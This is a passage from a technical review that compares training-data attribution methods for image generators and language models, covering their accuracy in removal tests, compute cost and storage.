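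The table shows what happened when they deleted the highest-ranked photographs and retrained. "Untuned" means the original DINO and caption embeddings.

| Method | Loss increase, 500 deleted | Loss increase, 4,000 deleted | Pixel change, 4,000 deleted | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.041 | – |
| Untuned embeddings | 0.0049 | 0.0080 | 0.058 | 19 milliseconds |
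| Student | 0.0053 | 0.0094 | 0.063 | 19 milliseconds |
| D-TRAK | 0.0054 | 0.0096 | 0.078 | 47 seconds |
| Teacher | 0.0058 | 0.0107 | 0.075 | 2.3 hours |

The student answers a query about 400,000 times faster than its teacher and about 1,000 times faster than the model generates a picture. When 4,000 photographs are deleted, the student keeps 81% of the teacher's advantage over random deletion when measured by loss and 64% when measured by pixels. But the untuned embeddings already reach 63% and 51%, so most of the student's accuracy comes from similarity and a smaller part from what it learned about influence.

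The preparation is worthwhile only for a service with many queries, because the teacher could have answered about 550 queries directly in the 1,250 hours spent on training data.

### Stable Diffusion and LAION

Wang and colleagues then applied the same method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M as the training set. They took 5,000 generated pictures from a public database of users' prompts, found the 100,000 nearest LAION images for each, and had the teacher rank a random fifth of those. This produced about 101 million rankings. Generating the training and validation data would have taken one processor 15,150 hours, or more than 20 months. Accuracy was still rising at 5,000 pictures, so more data would probably have helped.

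Tuning again brought the embeddings closer to the teacher's rankings, but captions mattered much more than they had on MSCOCO. A student that used only images did far worse than one that also used captions.

In one example, the prompt mentioned magical owls, and both the teacher and the student returned pictures of owls, although the generated picture contained none. Those images may have influenced the generated picture by teaching the model what the word "owls" means. But the teacher may also have been wrong. It unlearned the picture together with its caption by changing only the layers that process captions, so it could easily overestimate the influence of images with similar text.

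Wang and colleagues did not retrain Stable Diffusion, so they could not settle the question. The experiment shows only that a student can imitate the teacher on a very large collection, at least within a shortlist of 100,000 similar images.

### TIDE and the model's own activations

TIDE, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, takes its input from inside the generator. Its teacher is TID, the gradient-based method described earlier. The student computes an embedding as follows:

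1. Add noise to the image and run the generator on it once.
2. Collect the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. The generator is a transformer with 12 blocks, each of which produces a list of 768 numbers for every small patch of the image.
3. Add up the 12 lists for each patch.
4. Combine the patches into one list, using a layer that learns how much attention to give each patch.
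5. Pass the result through a small network to get an embedding of 768 numbers.

The student has 3.2 million parameters, about 3% as many as the generator. TIDE scores a training image by averaging the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query's over 32 noise levels. The query and all the training images get the same noise, as in MUCS. TIDE can compute the training embeddings in advance, so a new query needs only its own 32 forward passes and a search.

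Activations plausibly contain information about influence. In TID, the gradient for each layer combines the gradient at the layer's outputs with the layer's inputs, which are activations that a forward pass already provides. The student has to predict the output gradient from activations, and Liu and colleagues say there is still no general theory of when activations contain enough information to do this.

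TIDE also needs less compute to produce its training data than *Fast Data Attribution* does. Unlearning needs a separate run for every query, so Wang and colleagues had to choose their queries and shortlists in advance. TID needs only one forward and backward pass per image, and it can then compare any image with any other. TIDE therefore trains on random batches of 128 training images. One pass through the generator gives the activations for the student and the gradients for the teacher, and each image in the batch serves as a query against the other 127. Training uses the teacher's scores immediately, without storing them.

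The ranking loss compares two images at a time. For a query $i$ and candidates $j$ and $k$, let $c_{ij}$ and $c_{ik}$ be the student's similarities, and let $r_{ij}$ and $r_{ik}$ be the ranks that the teacher gives them. The student's probability that $j$ should come first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c_{ij}-c_{ik})}}$$

where $a$ is a scale that training adjusts. If the teacher ranks $j$ above $k$, the pair adds this amount to the loss:

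$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_{ij})}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_{ik})}\right|\times(-\log p)$$

The first factor gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. It equals 0.37 for the images in first and second place and 0.0003 for those in 100th and 101st, so the penalty for misordering the first two is over a thousand times as large. A batch contains about a million such comparisons.

However, only about one random batch in eight contains an image in the top 0.1% for a given query, so the highest-ranked images in a batch are usually only moderately influential. Wang and colleagues instead used shortlists made up mostly of close matches, with a few unrelated images. Nobody has tested the two approaches with the same teacher, so it is unclear which is better at finding the few most influential images.

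### How closely TIDE follows its teacher

TIDE is trained only on pairs of training images, but its users will query it with generated ones. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the student's rankings of the whole training set with TID's, using 20 generated queries in each of three runs per dataset. The Spearman correlation was 0.87 on CIFAR-10, 0.89 on ArtBench-10 and 0.86 on MSCOCO, so the student's rankings stay close to TID's when the queries are generated images. Added noise may help, because it hides some of the differences between real and generated images.

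These correlations are high, but they cover the entire ranking, and most users care about the top. If the two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.87 would mean that the student and the teacher shared only a little over half of their top 2%. The real overlap could be higher, because the ranking loss concentrates on the top. Removal tests are a better guide to how well the top of the ranking holds up, and TIDE did at least as well as TID in them on CIFAR-10.

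### What the student loses

A student model trained on rankings learns which photographs influenced a picture more than others, but not by how much. Its rankings therefore don't show whether the picture depends on a handful of photographs or draws a little from thousands. Wang and colleagues note this limitation in their own method, and it also applies to TIDE.

The student can also inherit its teacher's errors. Comparing the two cannot reveal these errors, because a student that reproduces a mistake gets a better agreement score than one that corrects it. The owl example may be a case of this. TIDE also learns TID's tendencies. In the examples that Liu and colleagues show, both give the lowest ranks to images with little visual content, such as sparse line drawings, objects on white backgrounds and dim night scenes. Such images may really have little influence on those queries, but the student's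 agreement with TID is not evidence that they do.

Finally, TIDE works only for the model and dataset it was trained on. Its embeddings depend on one generator's activations, and its rankings depend on that generator's gradients, so a developer who retrains the generator or adds new data would have to repeat the distillation. The embedding from *Fast Data Attribution* can process any captioned image because it uses DINO and CLIP, but it was also trained on one generator's rankings. The best inputs differed between the MSCOCO model and Stable Diffusion, which suggests that an embedding tuned for one would not work as well for the other.

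## Which methods give the most accuracy for their cost?

Accuracy figures from separate papers are hard to compare, because each group trains its own models and designs its own tests. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared seven methods on the same removal test. CLIP and DINO rank training images by their similarity to the query. D-TRAK, DAS and TID compare gradients. MUCS makes a copy of the model forget the query, and TIDE is a small network that imitates TID.

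The generators were all transformers with about 100 million parameters, trained separately on three datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Image width | Extra input to the generator | Images deleted per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 photographs | 32 pixels | None | 1,000 |
| ArtBench-10 | 49,917 paintings | 64 pixels | A style label | About 1,000 |
| MSCOCO | 118,287 photographs | 64 pixels | A caption, as a CLIP embedding | About 2,370 |

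Liu and colleagues ran the test six times per dataset. Each run used 20 queries, and for each query they deleted the top 2% of the training images. Every retrained model used the same random seed as the original. The next table gives the AUC (chance is 0.5) averaged over four similarity measures, with the standard error over the six runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
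| CLIP | 0.613 ± 0.007 | 0.590 ± 0.029 | 0.704 ± 0.026 |
| DINO | 0.631 ± 0.019 | 0.567 ± 0.032 | 0.731 ± 0.027 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 ± 0.033 | 0.720 ± 0.029 | 0.711 ± 0.028 |
| DAS | 0.762 ± 0.035 | 0.804 ± 0.022 | 0.733 ± 0.024 |
| MUCS | 0.870 ± 0.021 | 0.850 ± 0.012 | 0.738 ± 0.022 |
| TID | 0.835 ± 0.027 | 0.889 ± 0.009 | 0.783 ± 0.020 |
| TIDE | 0.858 ± 0.013 | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 0.748 ± 0.018 |

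### Which differences are larger than the noise

MUCS, TID and TIDE took the top three places on every dataset, but their order is mostly uncertain. If two methods have independent errors of 0.02 each, their scores must differ by about 0.06 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The top three are within 0.035 of each other on CIFAR-10, so TIDE's small lead over its teacher probably isn't meaningful. TID's 0.039 lead on ArtBench-10 is more convincing because the errors there are about half as large.

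On MSCOCO, the six methods other than TID are within 0.044 of each other, too close to rank with this test. Even TID's lead over MUCS is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference.

These comparisons may overstate the uncertainty in the differences between methods. Within a run, all methods share the same queries, original model and random control, so some of their error is common and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The table gives a standard error for each method separately, which doesn't show how much cancels.

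The scores also differ between papers. MUCS scored 0.897, 0.843 and 0.757 when Serrà and colleagues introduced it, compared with 0.870, 0.850 and 0.738 in Liu and colleagues' tests. DAS rose from 0.762 to 0.804 on ArtBench-10, which nearly halved its gap to MUCS. Across the five methods that both papers tested, scores differed by 0.023 on average. Serrà and colleagues computed the AUC over all 120 pictures together, while Liu and colleagues computed it for each run of 20 and averaged the six results, which may explain some of the difference.

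The earlier paper, by Serrà and colleagues, also includes a check on the noise. They tested a method that selects CIFAR-10 images by category label. Their CIFAR-10 generator takes no label, so the label has no connection with the query. The method should therefore score close to 0.5, but it scored 0.566.

An AUC measures how reliably a method's deletions can be told apart from random ones, but not how much they change the pictures, so Liu and colleagues also measured the average drop in similarity between the original and regenerated pictures. Random deletions lowered this similarity by about 2% to 3%.

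| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5.6% | 4.1% | 13.2% |
| DINO | 6.5% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| D-TRAK | 7.6% | 9.8% | 13.2% |
| DAS | 11.9% | 13.7% | 14.5% |
| MUCS | 16.3% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| TID | 15.8% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
| TIDE | 16.3% | 13.7% | 16.3% |

TIDE looks weaker on ArtBench-10 by this measure. Deleting the training images it picked changed the generated pictures no more than deleting those DAS picked, and clearly less than deleting those TID picked, so TIDE, which imitates TID, seems to have lost some of its teacher's accuracy there.

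### Why similarity does well on MSCOCO

CLIP and DINO are far behind DAS and MUCS on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10 but close to them on MSCOCO. The drops in similarity show that the gap narrowed because the two encoders improved. Deleting the training images they picked changed MSCOCO pictures at least twice as much as pictures from the other datasets, while the effect of MUCS stayed about the same.

The AUC makes the remaining gaps look smaller. DAS changed pictures more on MSCOCO than on CIFAR-10 but got a lower AUC, probably because MSCOCO pictures vary more in how much they change after any deletion.

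The choice of similarity measures also helps the encoders. On MSCOCO, CLIP and DINO had the two highest scores on CLIP-embedding similarity, which responds mainly to subject matter, and the two lowest on structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness. Without the CLIP measure, DINO's average falls from 0.731 to 0.704 and CLIP's from 0.704 to 0.672, while DAS and MUCS barely change, at 0.730 and 0.732.

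The most plausible reason that the encoders' selections matter more on MSCOCO is that its photographs are more varied, but this is conjecture. A CIFAR-10 class contains 5,000 photographs, so deleting 1,000 cars leaves thousands from which the model can learn to draw a car. In MSCOCO, 2,370 photographs may include most of those that show a particular subject. For a generated picture of skateboarding, all seven methods ranked skateboarding scenes highest. If a method can delete nearly all the photographs of a subject, it doesn't need to identify which of them mattered most.

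This explanation implies that the encoders should do relatively worse when fewer images are deleted, and results from Wang and colleagues fit that. They deleted images for one query at a time from the training set of a different MSCOCO model and measured the rise in loss. With 500 photographs deleted, CLIP's advantage over random deletion was 29% as large as that of their slow unlearning method. It was 34% as large with 1,000 deleted and 41% with 4,000. However, CLIP stayed well behind D-TRAK in those tests, so the near-tie that Liu and colleagues found doesn't always hold on MSCOCO.

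Captions may contribute too. The MSCOCO generator receives each caption as a CLIP embedding, and CLIP places an image close to its caption. When Serrà and colleagues selected photographs by caption similarity alone, the AUC was 0.629, compared with 0.549 for style labels on ArtBench-10. But DINO was trained without text and did at least as well as CLIP, so captions are probably not the main reason.

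A third possible reason is that pooling the deletions puts methods that pick the same images for several queries at a disadvantage. CLIP deleted 29.1% of MSCOCO, slightly more than MUCS did, but a smaller share of the other two datasets. Pooling can explain only part of the pattern, because DAS scored 0.131 higher than DINO on CIFAR-10 even though the two deleted almost the same number of images.

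The comparison may also understate what an encoder can do, because both removal studies used DINOv2, and the original DINO did better when Wang and colleagues tested the two on MSCOCO. Deleting 4,000 photographs chosen by the original DINO raised the loss by 0.0081, compared with 0.0063 for DINOv2.

### Time and storage

Liu and colleagues used a single H100 graphics processor to time the work that each method does once per training set. They also recorded how much each method has to store.

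| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98 seconds, 0.10 GB | 112 seconds, 0.10 GB | 277 seconds, 0.24 GB |
| DINO | 18 seconds, 0.15 GB | 18 seconds, 0.15 GB | 37 seconds, 0.36 GB |
| DAS | 18.1 hours, 3.3 GB | 12.3 hours, 3.3 GB | 38.1 hours, 7.8 GB |
| TID | 1.7 hours, 2.4 GB | 2.7 hours, 2.4 GB | 6.4 hours, 2.5 GB |
| TIDE | 3.8 hours, 0.15 GB | 4.2 hours, 0.15 GB | 10.0 hours, 0.36 GB |
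| MUCS | None | None | None |

Training one of these generators takes one to two days on the same kind of processor. Preparing TIDE therefore adds roughly a fifth to the training time, while preparing DAS adds about three-quarters. DAS took longer on CIFAR-10 than on ArtBench-10 because it used 100 noise levels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on the other two datasets.

TIDE's storage figures are too low because they count one embedding of 768 numbers per training image, while the accuracy results used 32 embeddings per image, one for each noise level. Storing all 32 takes about 4.9 GB for CIFAR-10 and 11.6 GB for MSCOCO, which is more than DAS needs. One embedding per image may be enough in practice, because Liu and colleagues found that changing the number of noise levels to 1 or 100 affected accuracy less than changing the random seed did.

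After preparation, CLIP, DINO, DAS and TIDE take less than a second per query, and TIDE takes only milliseconds. MUCS took 22.8 minutes per query on CIFAR-10, 24.2 on ArtBench-10 and 56.5 on MSCOCO in timings by Serrà and colleagues.

Those timings also include 41 to 114 minutes per query for DAS, which seems to contradict the figure of a fraction of a second. Serrà and colleagues probably divided the preparation time among 20 queries. Multiplying their DAS figures by 20 gives 22, 14 and 38 hours, close to the preparation times in the table. The same calculation for D-TRAK gives 19, 12 and 34 hours.

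Gradient-based methods can be slower than this at query time. Wang and colleagues measured 47 seconds per query for D-TRAK on MSCOCO, using an A100 GPU. D-TRAK's stored gradients took up 30 GB, compared with 19 GB for the training photographs.

For each new group of queries, TID must repeat about the same forward and backward passes over the training set as in its preparation, so its preparation time gives an estimate of its query time. On CIFAR-10, this is about 1.7 hours per group, or 5 minutes per query in groups of 20. The estimates are about 8 minutes per query on ArtBench-10 and 19 on MSCOCO. They exclude the time needed to compare the gradients.

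### How many queries justify the preparation?

MUCS is cheaper than TIDE for a few queries, because it needs no preparation. The break-even point is TIDE's preparation time divided by the time MUCS takes per query. On CIFAR-10 this is

$$\frac{3.8 \times 60}{22.8} = 10 \text{ queries}$$

The answer is 10.4 queries on ArtBench-10 and 10.6 on MSCOCO. The times come from two papers, but both used an H100 and nearly the same models.

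The next table gives the total processor time in hours on CIFAR-10, including preparation. It assumes that CLIP takes 10 milliseconds per query, as Wang and colleagues measured on an A100, and that TID handles up to 20 queries together.

| Queries | CLIP | TIDE | TID | DAS | MUCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 18 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 18 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 3.8 | 10 | 18 | 38 |
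| 10,000 | 0.06 | About 4 | About 850 | About 20 | 3,800 |

CLIP always takes the least computation, but it is much less accurate on CIFAR-10. Among the more accurate methods, MUCS is the best choice for one picture and TIDE for thousands. DAS is hard to justify at any number of queries, since TIDE prepares faster and had a higher AUC on all three datasets.

TID makes sense for a fixed batch of about 20 pictures when accuracy matters most. On ArtBench-10, such a batch would take about 5.4 hours, compared with 4.2 for TIDE and 8.1 for MUCS, and TID was the most accurate of the three. It is a poor choice when queries arrive one at a time, because each would then take more than two hours.

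These differences determine which methods a commercial service can afford. Wang and colleagues note that text-to-image platforms typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, tracing one MSCOCO picture with MUCS costs about $2.80. Preparing TIDE costs about $30, which is less than a cent per picture after 3,000 queries.

The developer has to repeat that preparation every time the generator is retrained. Checking the result also takes longer than producing it. A removal test requires retraining at least two models, one without the selected images and one without a randomly chosen set, and each retraining takes one to two days.

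If MUCS measured the loss on only a shortlist of the 10,000 MSCOCO photographs most similar to the query, each query would take about 5 minutes instead of 57, and TIDE would need less total computing time than MUCS only after about 125 queries. Nobody has tried this with MUCS, and it might reduce accuracy, especially on paintings, where MUCS and CLIP choose mostly different images.

### What the comparison leaves out

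Liu and colleagues cite NDA, the patch-based method by Zhao and colleagues, but did not test it, although it beat CLIP similarity in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. Without a result on this benchmark, we can't tell whether NDA is a better choice than CLIP or DINO for someone with no access to the model. The comparison also omits the distilled embedding by Wang and colleagues, the closest alternative to TIDE. Preparing that embedding probably takes much more computation than preparing TIDE, because its training data for MSCOCO consisted of 50 million rankings by a slow unlearning method.

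The models were small, and the pictures were at most 64 pixels wide. Preparation takes longer for larger images, so the number of images alone does not predict the time it takes. For each image and noise level, DAS took 13 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 23 on MSCOCO. These experiments cannot establish accuracy at larger scales, because every result depends on retraining.

All the generators were also EDM diffusion models, which predict the clean image instead of the noise. Liu and colleagues therefore had to adapt D-TRAK and DAS, which were designed for models that predict the noise. The original versions might do better on those models.

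The three highest-scoring methods also share authors. Liu and colleagues created TID and TIDE. Three of the nine researchers, Joan Serrà, Wei-Hsiang Liao and Yuki Mitsufuji, had earlier helped create MUCS and the removal test. People know their own methods best and tend to develop them with their own test in mind. This alone probably does not explain the large gaps on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, but the results would be more credible if another group reproduced them, and the code for MUCS is public.

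The final table compares the methods' access requirements, compute and accuracy. Time ranges go from the fastest dataset to the slowest, and times are for one H100 unless marked otherwise. D-TRAK's preparation time and TID's query time are the estimates given above.

| Method | Access needed | One-off cost | Cost per query | AUC on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Query and training images | 2–5 minutes | About 10 milliseconds (A100) | 0.613, 0.590, 0.704 |
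| DINO | Query and training images | 18–37 seconds | Under a second | 0.631, 0.567, 0.731 |
| NDA | Query and training images | Almost none | Not timed | Not run |
| D-TRAK | Gradients in advance and for each query | 12–34 hours | 47 seconds (A100) | 0.671, 0.720, 0.711 |
| DAS | Gradients in advance and for each query | 12–38 hours | Under a second | 0.762, 0.804, 0.733 |
| TID | Gradients in advance and for each query | 1.7–6.4 hours | 5–19 minutes in groups of 20 | 0.835, 0.889, 0.783 |
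| MUCS | Fine-tuning for each query | None | 23–57 minutes | 0.870, 0.850, 0.738 |
| Distilled embedding (Wang and colleagues) | Gradients in advance, then only the query and its caption | 50 million rankings by its teacher | 19 milliseconds (A100) | Not run |
| TIDE | Gradients in advance, then forward passes | 3.8–10 hours | Milliseconds | 0.858, 0.850, 0.748 |

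## Do the same trade-offs hold for language models and music?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a passage is the average negative log probability it assigned to the tokens that came next. Measuring this loss takes a single forward pass, whereas measuring a diffusion model's loss takes one for each of many noise levels.

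Each example therefore takes less computation, but there are far more of them. The training data of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Researchers can't retrain a model this large to check attributions, so they retrain small models, fine-tune larger ones on subsets, or use a substitute for retraining.

In tests that involve retraining, the trade-off looks much as it does for images. Ordinary similarity is fast but predicts influence poorly, while gradients predict it better but require much more computation. The evidence for large models trained from scratch is weaker and partly contradictory. Text also offers exact matches, which images rarely do, because generated sentences often contain phrases that appear word for word in the training data.

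### Does a passage that states a fact also influence the model?

BM25, a ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with the query:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w+k_1\,(1-b+b\,L_d)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, $f_w$ is how often $w$ occurs in document $d$, and $L_d$ is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. In a collection of a million documents, the logarithm is 9.2 for a word found in 100 of them and 0.7 for a word found in half of them, so a shared rare name counts about 13 times as much as a shared common word. BM25 uses neither the language model nor its gradients.

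In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with gradients on a model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They traced 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. For each fact, they checked whether a passage states it and whether the passage changes the model's probability of giving the right answer.

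To answer the first question, they had another language model judge whether each passage supported the fact. They report the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the first supporting passage is always ranked first and 0.5 if it is always ranked second. To answer the second question, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They call this test a tail-patch and averaged the change over the top ten passages.

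Their gradient method, TrackStar, shortens each passage's gradient by random projection, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length one.

| Method | MRR | Supporting passage in top ten | Tail-patch change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its projected-gradient curvature matrix | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
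| Also without scaling to length one | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model's answer 2.5 times as much. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

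Many of the passages TrackStar chose seem to support a guess. The model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a professor who shares only his first name. That passage may have strengthened the model's link between Ethiopian names and Ethiopian places. Other passages were noise, such as a gaming podcast for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. As the models grew and trained for longer, more of the chosen passages stated the fact.

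Chang and colleagues did not check these results by retraining, and the tail-patch is an imperfect substitute. To a first approximation, one small training step on a passage changes the answer's probability in proportion to the inner product of the passage's and the answer's gradients, which is close to what a gradient method calculates. The test therefore favours gradient methods. It also measures the effect of training on a passage again, whereas influence concerns what would have happened if the model had never been trained on it. Once a model has learned a fact, training on another statement of it has little effect, even if the model learned the fact from similar statements.

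The last row of the table also shows how fragile gradient-based rankings are at this scale. Without scaling, long and irrelevant passages with large gradients dominate the ranking. Such problems did not show up in an older benchmark used in *TRAK* because it fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia abstracts and searched only a few hundred candidates per fact. When Chang and colleagues reproduced TRAK in that small setting, its MRR was 0.401, but it fell to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates.

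In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did use retraining, but to establish the source of an ability rather than to test whether removing the top-ranked examples would matter. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with the full corpus and once without the sentences that contain a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model passes a test of that pattern or fact, the removed sentences must be the source of the ability. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

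### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

BM25 ignores word order. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, a different group from the creators of TIDE, describe a system at Ai2 that looks for long word-for-word matches between a response and everything the model trained on. It works in five steps:

1. Find every phrase in the response that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching phrase. A phrase can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
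2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase, and keep the phrases with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long phrases with unusual words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each phrase.
4. Merge overlapping phrases and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the prompt and response as the query.

The first step is the hard one, and it relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Suppose the training data is "the cat sat on the mat" and the response contains "the cat ran". In the list, "the cat ran" would fall just before "the cat sat on the mat", and the two share the words "the cat". Because the list is alphabetical, the longest match is always with one of the two entries next to where the response text would fall. One search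 for each starting position in the response therefore finds the longest match from that position. Each search repeatedly halves the list, which takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens.

On a machine without a graphics processor, OLMoTrace took an average of 4.46 seconds for responses that averaged 458 tokens. Its index fits on 40 terabytes of disk, or at most 9 bytes per training token. TrackStar's stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, or about 540 bytes per token.

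A match shows that a phrase is in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the response, or as evidence or citations for it. But they chose the method because they assumed that documents with overlapping text are likely to be influential. They had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance, and the first document scored an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. They did not test their assumption about influence by retraining.

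Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was 0.30 to 0.45 lower than a competing method's, because each new name splits the match into short fragments that many documents share. The study measured how well each method found the original code and involved no retraining.

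### Hidden activations and learned embeddings

A language model's activations provide another measure of similarity. RepSim runs every text through the model once and compares the final layer's activations at the last token. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), RepSim was better than influence functions at finding training examples from the same class as the query, with accuracy and coverage between 89% and 100%. On two of three tasks, models fine-tuned on examples selected by RepSim also did better than models fine-tuned on examples selected by influence functions. Although this check involves new training, it shows which examples are useful for a task, not which ones an existing output depended on.

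A test that comes closer to measuring influence gives very different results. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets. They then calculated the LDS, which checked the attributions against the results of this fine-tuning.

| Method | What it compares | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
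|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS | Final-layer activations | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 | 0.039 |
| GTE-Small | Ordinary text embeddings | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| TF-IDF | Weighted word overlap | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
| LoGra | Projected, curvature-corrected gradients | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| AirRep | Embeddings trained on retraining results | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

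Activations, ordinary embeddings and word overlap predicted almost nothing on three of the four datasets. The word-overlap measure, TF-IDF, which is related to BM25, did best of these three methods on average. On SafeRLHF, which mixes safe and unsafe answers, ordinary embeddings did as well as gradients, probably in part because the two kinds of answer are easy to tell apart. For 91% of queries, the training example with the most similar ordinary embedding had the same safety label.

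These results suggest treating activation similarity as a description of which examples a model represents similarly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats its own retrieval system this way. The system ranks training texts by the model's internal representations, and the paper explicitly does not claim that those texts influenced the output.

AirRep, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, starts with GTE-Small and trains it on the results of retraining:

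1. Draw 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each, and fine-tune a copy of the language model on each subset.
2. Measure each copy's loss on examples held out from training.
3. Train the encoder so that, for a given held-out example, its scores predict which of two subsets led to the lower loss.

Datamodels, described earlier, learn a weight for each training example, so they do not apply to new data. AirRep instead learns an encoder that can process any text. Sun and colleagues tested it on datasets outside its training data and on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, although all the fine-tuned copies had 0.5 billion parameters.

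AirRep also doesn't simply add up the scores of a group. If $u$ is the query's embedding and $v_i$ is that of training example $i$, the score of a subset $S$ is

$$f(u,S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,u^\top v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|u^\top v_i|}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{|u^\top v_j|}}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ let a few close matches outweigh many loose ones, much as the tenth power does in FrED. When Sun and colleagues trained AirRep with a plain average instead, its average LDS fell from 0.262 to 0.198, only slightly above LoGra's 0.185. Most of AirRep's lead over gradients therefore depends on how it combines examples, and its lead in ranking individual examples may be small. Adding the same weights to LoGra barely helped, so the encoder has to be trained with them.

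A query to AirRep needs no gradients and no language model, and the encoder is about 80 times faster than LoGra. But preparing AirRep required 10,000 fine-tuning runs, so unlike BM25, it does not avoid retraining. Sun and colleagues also trained a version on less data that performs as well as a small version of LoGra. With preparation included, this version requires less computation than the small LoGra when there are more than about 475,000 examples to process.

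Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to get the benefit of many subsets without training a model on each. They keep the language model fixed and learn a small correction to its output for each subset, which improves its predictions on that subset and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. For a new query, they apply every correction and record how the loss changes. If $M$ records which examples are in which subset and $y$ holds the changes, they look for influences $w$ that minimise

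$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term pushes most influences to exactly zero, which is necessary because Dagli and colleagues' largest experiment has only 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million training examples. By their calculation, 1,000 subsets are enough to recover about 50 influential examples. An output that draws a little from thousands of texts would not fit the assumption that only a few examples have influence. Their main test was the LDS, which relies on retraining. For models trained from scratch, they report a higher score than earlier methods, at more than 12 times the speed.

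### Getting more from fewer gradients

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, which applies mirrored unlearning to text and adds its opposite. DABGO makes two copies of the model, then takes ten gradient steps on one to make the generated text less likely and ten on the other to make it more likely. Each training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. The method estimates once which parameters matter most to the training data. After that, each query requires two forward passes over the whole corpus but no gradients for individual training passages.

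They tested two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. The table shows how much one training step on each method's top ten passages changed the probability of the generated text, in either direction.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko text embeddings | 29.9% | 215.8% |
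| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

DABGO did best with ten passages, although BM25 beat it on Wikipedia when the test used only the top passage. Using both copies worked better than using either alone. With three passages, the change was 101% for DABGO, which uses both, 83% for the forgetting copy alone and 23% for the other copy alone.

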